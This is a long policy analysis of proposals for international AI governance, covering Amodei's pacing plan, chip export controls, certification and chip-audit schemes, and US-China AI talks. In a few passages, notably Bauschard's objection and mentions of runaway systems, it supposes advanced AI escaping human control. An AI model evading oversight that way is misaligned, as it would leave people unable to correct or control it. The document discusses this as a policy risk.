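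The last step is coordination with China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with shared tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in between. Amodei says the parties must either be able to verify any such agreement well or keep it so limited that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. He considers a broad limit on the rate of AI progress much harder to reach, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

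Since the order is flexible, the United States and China could ban AI-assisted biological weapons before American companies agreed on their own standards. The chip controls would stay in force throughout.

### The November sequel

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second part with five principles for US legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would have to give evaluators employee-like access, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more advanced successor.

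Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It would give people time to study a model before that model sped up work on the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself but exempts safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls that delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

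On Amodei's figures, a company that produced a much stronger model twice a year, and was delayed the full 60 to 90 days each time, would lose four to six months a year. A lead of 6 to 12 months over a rival that did not slow down would then last between one and three years. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model and Chinese developers who distil American models would have to wait too. But a slowdown much longer than this would need either a bigger lead or China's agreement. Amodei asks Congress to secure the bigger lead through three pending bills on chip controls, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security.

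Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that bound everyone.

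### How to get a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case for the lead. The company expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028 and describes two versions of that year. In the version it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China's army and industry have adopted them quickly, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the poorer parts of the world.

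To reach the first version, Anthropic wants the United States to close the routes through which Chinese developers still get American computing power: smuggled chips, foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The paper also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since narrowed that route.

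The company also wants Congress to make large-scale distillation clearly illegal, and the government to help American developers share information about it. It accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Chip controls would also help limit distillation, since it takes a lot of compute. Finally, the company wants Washington to promote American chips and models abroad before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves.

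In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned these national measures into a plan for an alliance. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI and spread the economic benefits among members. The coalition would begin with like-minded countries and admit others as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Like the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the plan would provide chips to members and deny them to outsiders. Unlike under the treaty, members would continue developing AI, and China would start outside the coalition.

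### From chip controls to a deal with China

Several assumptions must hold for a tighter chip rule to lead to an agreement with Beijing, and Anthropic defends some far better than others. It gives the most evidence for the assumption that the controls keep computing power from China. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

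Anthropic also argues that a shortage of chips leads to weaker models, because developers need chips to run the experiments that produce better training methods. A country with few chips would therefore fall behind in methods as well as scale. Yet in May, after more than three years of controls, the company put the American lead at "several months" or more. It blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation for the narrow lead. If it is right, closing those routes should widen the lead, though perhaps not by much if Chinese developers owe their position mainly to efficient methods. How much the controls have delayed Chinese developers so far is disputed.

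The case is weaker on whether anyone would use the lead for safety. Anthropic argues that a close race with China pushes companies to release models without proper tests and makes governments afraid to regulate. That is plausible, but a comfortable lead would not necessarily make them careful. American companies also race one another and, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. Only the domestic part of his plan addresses that race, and President Trump has called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy". Wiblin expects majorities in both parties of the new Congress to support stronger export controls, but thinks a strong AI safety law could hardly win the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto. Congress could well pass the chip controls without the slowdown they are meant to make possible, leaving the United States with a longer lead but no plan to use it for safety.

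Amodei's timelines are also hard to reconcile. He fears a catastrophic swarm within 6 to 12 months, but his chip measures would widen the lead over three to five years. To slow down in time for the most urgent danger, companies would have to rely on the lead they have now.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even a two-year lead would be too short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks this would probably require an agreement with China, so he reverses Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.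 They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while their government looked for ways to slow China down.

Anthropic mostly assumes that a lead would make China readier to cooperate. It writes that the prospects for engagement are best when the United States has a large advantage, and that the lead would give Washington leverage over AI governance and trade. It gives no historical example and does not say what Washington would offer. A China far behind might accept limits on a race it was losing, or accept inspections in return for chips. But neither the May paper nor the June essay proposes trading chips for anything less than membership of the coalition. A country that is behind also has an obvious reason to refuse limits that would keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that makes second place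 permanent.

People outside Anthropic share the assumption. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend a longer lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, though they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Against this, The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader would like to pause, but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. According to the newspaper, this situation ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that is right, evidence about dangerous incidents might do more than export controls to persuade Beijing to negotiate. Amodei's essay has one sentence on sharing such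 evidence and three paragraphs on chips.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials responded to the September essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already used the phrase about the June essay, so the comparison did not come only from Chinese state media. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry took the September essay as proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony".

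Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the more specific complaint. He said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in New York raised the same difficulty without the hostility, asking what cooperation on safety would look like for a country denied the chips.

Amodei's June essay contains a partial reply, since any country that meets the coalition's standards could join and get chips. But one standard is to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of practising in Xinjiang. China's present government could not join without changing how it rules, so the offer must look to Beijing much like exclusion.

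The plan does reflect Cold War thinking, as critics charge, but that does not show it would fail. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and Washington and Moscow still signed the SALT agreements, which capped their nuclear missiles. Amodei takes SALT as the model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. An objection that is harder to answer is that such a limit would be more difficult to verify. Satellites could count missiles, but, as The New Indian Express observes, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

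### The charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, thinks Anthropic treats guesses as certainties. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he questions seven assumptions in the May paper, beginning with when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, the paper now says 2028, and Ding has heard since 2017 that it is two years away.

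He also doubts that armies could put new AI abilities into the field "in weeks, not years", as Anthropic claims. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that countries took decades to absorb them. China is often slow to do this, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI changes the balance of power only after ten years or more, China has time to build its own chip industry and escape the chip controls, and the United States will have accepted their drawbacks for little benefit.

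One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid progress through recursive self-improvement. Events since May give that reply some support. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that capabilities could arrive soon, though it does not show that governments and factories would adopt them soon. Some uses do spread fast. Firefox's developers used an Anthropic model called Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AI may therefore change cyberattack and defence as soon as Anthropic expects, while most of the economy changes at the slower pace Ding expects.

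Ding is not convinced that a large American lead is safer, either. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each team knows only its own capability. In this model, extra teams increase the danger at low levels of capability and reduce it at higher ones. The result weakens Anthropic's claim but does not refute it, because it concerns the number of competitors rather than the distance between two of them. Ding also warns that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China, particularly if an agreement later depended on monitoring equipment inside the chips. He allows that the controls might be worth the harm to cooperation, but objects that Anthropic does not mention that harm.

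Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises a related objection in *The Race to What?* (2026). He argues that Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes that the same systems would obey Beijing. Amodei's answer is that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in both cases, because Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies try to prevent, and if their systems stayed under control, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that military power also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained people, which a country doesn't gain by having a model that scores well on tests.

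### Who would be left out

A coalition of democracies could write rules for its own companies, but a pathogen designed with AI or a runaway system would not stay inside its borders. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes that authority over the most dangerous systems should rest with a body seen as legitimate beyond any single coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification before the next big advance in AI, and would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting test standards.

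Amodei would accept that the risk is global, since his third step exists for that reason. He argues for starting with democracies on the practical grounds that they already have most of the advanced chips and can agree among themselves sooner. The UN route would give more countries a voice, but it offers no obvious way to make Washington or Beijing comply with the result. Still, the objection exposes a gap in his plan. Most countries have no frontier developer and are not adversaries of the United States, but until they join, they would live with rules, and perhaps accidents, that they had no say in.

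### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Amodei published the September essay, and he published the sequel days after the listing. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and had boasted of a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone would suit the leading company. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing added that Anthropic competes with China's open models, which chip controls and penalties for distillation would hold back. Critics of the November proposals also fear that only companies with large legal teams could comply with them.

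Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic too. He opposes any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules or would weaken companies' liability for harm. Anthropic's legislative framework, published in June, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, but a serious challenger would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, accepts that it sometimes does.

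Anthropic's interest varies across the parts of the plan. The waiting period, the evaluators and the delayed training run slow Anthropic down and cost it money, which is some evidence that it means what it says about safety. The chip controls burden it very little, because Nvidia loses the sales and Chinese competitors lose the chips. Anthropic's sincerity is therefore harder to test on this subject, and its claims about how far the controls would extend the lead need support from people with nothing to gain from the controls.

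## Chips and market access for states that accept inspection

Amodei's coalition would supply chips to governments that meet its political standards, and China's government could not meet them without changing how it rules. Other proposals require only that a state regulate its own AI developers and let an international body check the results, so in principle China could join on the same terms as Canada. In return, a state would keep its access to advanced chips and, in some versions, to foreign customers.

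### Calls for an IAEA for AI

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post proposing an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The agency would inspect AI projects above some level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of the resulting systems. The post did not explain why a government would let the inspectors in.

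OpenAI came back to the idea three years later. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the United States could use its lead in AI to set up a global body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The body could resemble the IAEA, and governments could build it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes other countries are developing. Some of those offices already exist, so the plan would be quick to start. But testing offices cannot make anyone act on their findings, and Lehane seemed to keep trade out of the plan, saying that AI "transcends" many traditional trade issues. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports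 that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would let China help set global guidelines. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the two countries might agree on cyber standards but expected only limited results.

In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (26 August 2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed new national bodies and an international organisation modelled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties, according to GeekWire. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he does not expect one. He thinks China might accept limits on the release of dangerous models if the United States went first, and that other countries could then support the same rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بيل غيتس يرتب لمناقشة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي مع الرئيس الصيني*. This reverses Amodei's order, in which the United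 States first extends its lead.

Two of Gates's three models use trade to secure compliance. Under the aviation model, a country can keep out the airlines of a state with poor safety oversight. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 forbids its parties to trade ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside it. The most detailed design of this kind also starts from the aviation model.

### Certifying countries

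*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. National regulators would license and supervise their own companies. The organisation would check that each country had put the agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Its staff would not normally deal with companies directly, so a government would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would take trade secrets. A state too poor to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

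Aviation already ties market access to inspection. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country doesn't meet the same standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. A state that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet the standards. Shipping has a similar system, in which ports can detain vessels from countries that fall short.

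For AI, members would adopt two trade rules. They would import AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified, and would not export advanced chips, models or other inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a country to write both rules into its own law before it can be certified. Most treaties are hard to enforce because punishing a violator is a burden that each government would rather leave to the others. Under these rules, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it.

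Take an imaginary country, Vesland, with a data centre of 2,000 H100s and a start-up that sells a medical AI model abroad. To join, it passes laws that require three kinds of licence. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds as examples:

- A developer needs a licence to train or release a model that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A company needs one if it trains models with more than a set amount of compute.
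- A data centre needs one if it has more than about 1,000 data-centre chips.

Vesland's data centre is large enough to need a licence. Its operator has to account for every chip it buys, protect customers' models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers and report any frontier training. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the data centre's 2,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The start-up therefore needs a licence too, and has to describe its data, hardware and training plan to the regulator in advance. The draft treaty for a halt would forbid a run of that size, but in Vesland the start-up can go ahead if the regulator approves. The international organisation audits the regulator and certifies Vesland, so the start-up can sell in every member country and the data centre can order new chips.

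Some years later, Vesland's government lets a favoured company train a large model without a licence. The organisation compares the regulator's accounts with its own records of who owns AI chips and where they are, finds that they do not match, and withdraws the certificate. Hospitals in member countries then have to stop buying the start-up's model, and chipmakers cancel the data centre's orders, without any government having to propose sanctions. The start-up did nothing wrong, but it now has a strong reason to lobby its own government to get the certificate back. The scheme would depend in large part on this pressure.

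Some evidence supports relying on trade. A 2022 review of international treaties, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that trade penalties caused the success, because governments may attach them mainly to problems they already want to solve.

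An import ban is much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A border official can see where an airliner is registered but can't tell whether a shirt was designed with uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control. A ban would probably stop paid services from known companies but miss models that anyone can download. The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so Vesland could have avoided its penalty by calling its secret project military. Trager and colleagues justify this exclusion on the grounds that private companies do most frontier work and that military arms control will take longer.

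Exporters could also weaken the scheme. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. If a country passed every audit and the United States still refused to sell it chips, other countries might see less reason to accept inspection. The scheme also needs the largest markets to stay in. If one or two of them left, the remaining members would lose much of their reason to comply, and some might leave too.

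Powerful states would also have to agree on who runs the organisation. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge, so Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should be a UN agency. It could instead be an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar rule for AI would seat both the United States and China without naming them. A small group of countries could set up the organisation and admit others later.

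### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to chips as the only incentive. He copies the nuclear division of labour between an agency that inspects and a treaty that governs who may receive supplies. Countries would first regulate frontier AI at home. An International AI Agency would then bring their rules into line and monitor them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would grow out of existing US and allied export controls.

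Belfield has a good reason to think chips might be enough. Each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A state that lost access to those companies would struggle to buy elsewhere.

Vesland's obligations would be lighter under this plan, because Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate used above, Vesland's 2,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform that many operations, so the medical start-up could carry on as before. But if Vesland wanted to import 50,000 chips, it would first have to make developers notify the government of frontier training runs, assess the risks beforehand and protect their models from theft. Regulators might later have to approve each run and each release.

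Auditors would also receive regular reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. In one proposed method, they would send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a training run could not answer in time, so the auditor would learn that it was in use but not what it was computing. The International AI Agency would monitor this system and eventually send inspectors. Each imported chip would have a unique number in an international registry that records every transfer, and random audits would check that chips are where the registry lists them. Later chips might have built-in hardware security features.

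If an audit then found 3,000 H100s missing, Vesland would lose its certification and could import no more advanced chips, but those it already had would go on working. At the same rate, the missing 3,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months, probably before the lack of new chips did the country much harm. The penalty would get worse each year as Vesland's hardware fell behind, so it would be a stronger deterrent to a government that wanted a lasting AI industry than to one that wanted a single dangerous model. Trager's import rule would at least cost Vesland money straight away.

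Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. In his plan, the agency would start with tests of frontier models and a network of national AI safety institutes, roughly as Lehane proposed in 2026. It would then add agreed safeguards, then monitoring, and then trial inspections. The chip agreement would start with the registry and be linked to the agency's safeguards last. Existing export controls could stay in force in the meantime, so the United States would take little risk by starting. China would wait a long time to see any benefit, as it would under the draft treaty for a halt.

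The controls of December 2026 are an awkward base for such an agreement because they depend on where a chip is going and who owns the company that will use it, not on whether the destination country regulates frontier training. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer, since it allowed more chips to governments that signed an agreement with Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the rule's country tiers and using chips as leverage, but the Trump administration did neither in its November rule. The United States has also weakened its own oversight. Belfield counted on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, the United States, the main supplier of chips, would not meet the condition it was setting for its customers.

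Belfield's argument depends on the assumption that frontier AI will keep needing more computing power. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

He also proposes that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. Agreements with adversaries would come last, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects. China could buy chips if its regulation passed the agency's tests, but it would stay outside the leading project until that last stage.

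### A threat aimed at China

Losing a certificate would hurt Vesland much more than China, which has a huge home market and makes some of its own chips. In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. The most obvious things to throttle are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

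Goldstein and Salib had earlier put more weight on rewards. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) called the race for AI supremacy misguided and urged both governments to back a single leading laboratory together. Their later proposal also seeks a mutual arrangement, but adds a penalty for refusing it.

A threat of this kind works only if carrying it out would hurt the target, and the United States probably could still hurt Chinese developers in October 2026. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* (2026) estimates that rented foreign chips supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. Six weeks later Washington restricted that source without asking Beijing for anything in return, so it has less left to threaten. It could still offer to reverse the rule as part of a deal, or threaten to cut off the access that remains, such as renting chips inside the United States.

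Beijing also has to believe that Washington will carry out the threat if China refuses and hold back if China agrees. Both are hard to believe after the reversals on chip controls in 2026, which had nothing to do with any Chinese promise about AI safety. If Chinese leaders think they can talk Trump into loosening the controls again, they have little reason to agree to a slowdown in exchange for relief.

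The slowdown itself is the harder problem. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A slowdown that bound both countries now would freeze the race while the United States was still ahead. This supports Goldstein and Salib's premise, but it also means a mutual deal is not necessarily an equal one. If both countries advanced at half speed, China would stay behind. But if the deal set a fixed ceiling on the size of training runs, the United States would reach it first and then have to wait while China caught up. Any deal that didn't leave China permanently behind would therefore require the United States to give up some of its lead, however strong the threat behind the deal.

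Other analysts doubt that any offer or threat would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the Chinese government is largely unwilling to make strong international commitments on AI safety or to keep them. Throttling might then lead China to sign an agreement without changing its behaviour much, and the United States would have given up its leverage for a promise it could not trust.

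### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Most states join the IAEA for the benefits rather than the inspections. They're "in it for the carrots", as Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a London non-profit, puts it in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* The agency gives its members help with radiotherapy, nuclear power plants and much else. An AI agency would need to offer something of comparable value.

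States that accept inspection could be offered access to the best models. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2023 that countries that accepted controls could use very capable models for scientific research, though not to make biological weapons. Robichaud was doubtful even then, because companies were already spreading AI around the world without an agency's help. The offer is weaker now. According to The Brussels Times, the American share of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, has fallen from around 70 to about 30 per cent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A government that can get a good model this cheaply will not accept much inspection to get a slightly better one.

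Chips are a better reward because they are scarce and few companies can make them. But most countries want them to run AI models, not to compete at the frontier. Belfield projects that the largest possible training run in 2030 would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Vesland could never afford that, so it loses almost nothing by promising not to attempt such a run without permission. The United States and China would give up much more by making the same promise, and neither depends on the other members for chips the way Vesland does. The reward therefore works best on the countries whose restraint matters least, although it would still help to stop them from hosting somebody else's secret project.

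The nuclear bargain had the same bias but could work despite it, because its main aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An AI regime that exempted the leading developers would miss most of the danger. Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important for their security and could not replace with another weapon. The ozone treaties are a weak precedent, because no army depended on the chemicals and industry found substitutes.

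Nuclear controls also followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed what the controls were meant to prevent. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said in 2023 that the debate about AI treaties might be ahead of its time, and that political will could grow if systems clearly began to threaten civilisation. She also noted that people who want controls now reply by asking whether the world has to wait for a catastrophe. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has given governments a real incident to discuss, though it killed nobody.

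Robichaud thinks the best lesson from the nuclear case is that weak institutions can improve. The IAEA's early inspections missed a great deal, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That favours starting early with a modest agency, as Belfield recommends. However, AI inspectors may have less time to learn from their mistakes than nuclear inspectors, who had decades.

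### One agency or several

Many of the proposals above assume a single central body. The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2024 that governments were more likely to end up with a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. In climate policy, for example, one body assesses the science, a UN convention hosts the negotiations, separate funds pay for projects, and smaller groups of countries make their own deals.

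Carnegie expects the same in AI because the tasks are very different. Governments need a shared scientific assessment, common standards, a way to spread the benefits, and protection against dangerous uses. Almost every country could take part in the scientific assessment, while protection against dangerous uses might work only among a few states with relevant technology. Separate bodies can have different members, and many can begin with voluntary commitments without waiting for a treaty. But with nobody in charge, they may duplicate some work and neglect the rest. A government that dislikes one institution can also turn to another or found a rival, which Carnegie considers especially likely between the United States and China.

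Events have largely followed this forecast. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) found in their discussion of that summer's AI meetings that the UN's forum on AI was advancing and that China hoped to build an alternative set of institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to create a Chinese-backed organisation for AI cooperation, according to the Financial Express. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on the minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure that AI requires.

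Overlap could ruin a scheme that offers chips in return for inspections, though it does little harm to scientific panels. A state will accept inspectors to get chips only if it cannot buy similar chips without inspection. Export-control groups address this with a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. China is unlikely to follow such a policy if the group excludes it. Its factories currently make too few advanced chips to supply many other countries, so the incentive to accept inspection could last for some years, but it would weaken as Chinese production grew.

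Rival blocs could still recognise the same certificate. The United States, China and the European Union all use the same aviation standards at their own borders, and none had to join another's alliance to do so. In August 2026, however, Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework. Kazakhstan had already joined both. If Washington makes it choose, its place in the American chip supply chain will depend on which bloc it picks, not on whether it allows inspections of its data centres.

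## Talks and monitoring tools first, with chip controls left out

The draft treaty for a halt, Amodei's coalition and the certification schemes all make oversight depend on who may buy chips. None can make much progress with China while Washington and Beijing are quarrelling over chips. A more modest approach leaves out chip controls and starts with accident warnings, shared tests and monitoring tools. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that such practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

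### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the ministry's account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them, and China also took a "firm stance" against American restrictions on its AI industry.

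Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the conversation drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. That can be only part of the explanation, because China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also sent people. The American delegation also included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and Chinese officials were unlikely to ignore its presence.

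The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with earlier climate talks, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for security risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Better-matched delegations would not remove that suspicion, and the chip controls give Beijing some reason for it.

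In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it a good model. Each government already intended to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. But a promise to do what each already intended is weak evidence of whether either would accept a limit it disliked. The statement also covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still misread a radar signal or recommend a strike to the person who decides.

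The Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump visited Beijing the next month, and he and Xi agreed to resume official talks.

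### The September texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue. They have already held a first session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which lists the dialogue among the results of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September. Trump and Xi then announced it during Xi's state visit to Washington. The American wording appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together. They are nearly identical, but differ on these points:

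| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not contain it. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so both governments probably have the same channel in mind. The difference would matter more in a binding text, because a channel limited to superintelligence as the halt treaty defines it would not cover any existing system.

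The other differences are small. "Established" fits the Chinese ministry's claim that a session had already taken place, and "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October. More importantly, neither passage defines an incident, names the officials who would send and receive warnings, sets a deadline for sending them, or mentions export controls.

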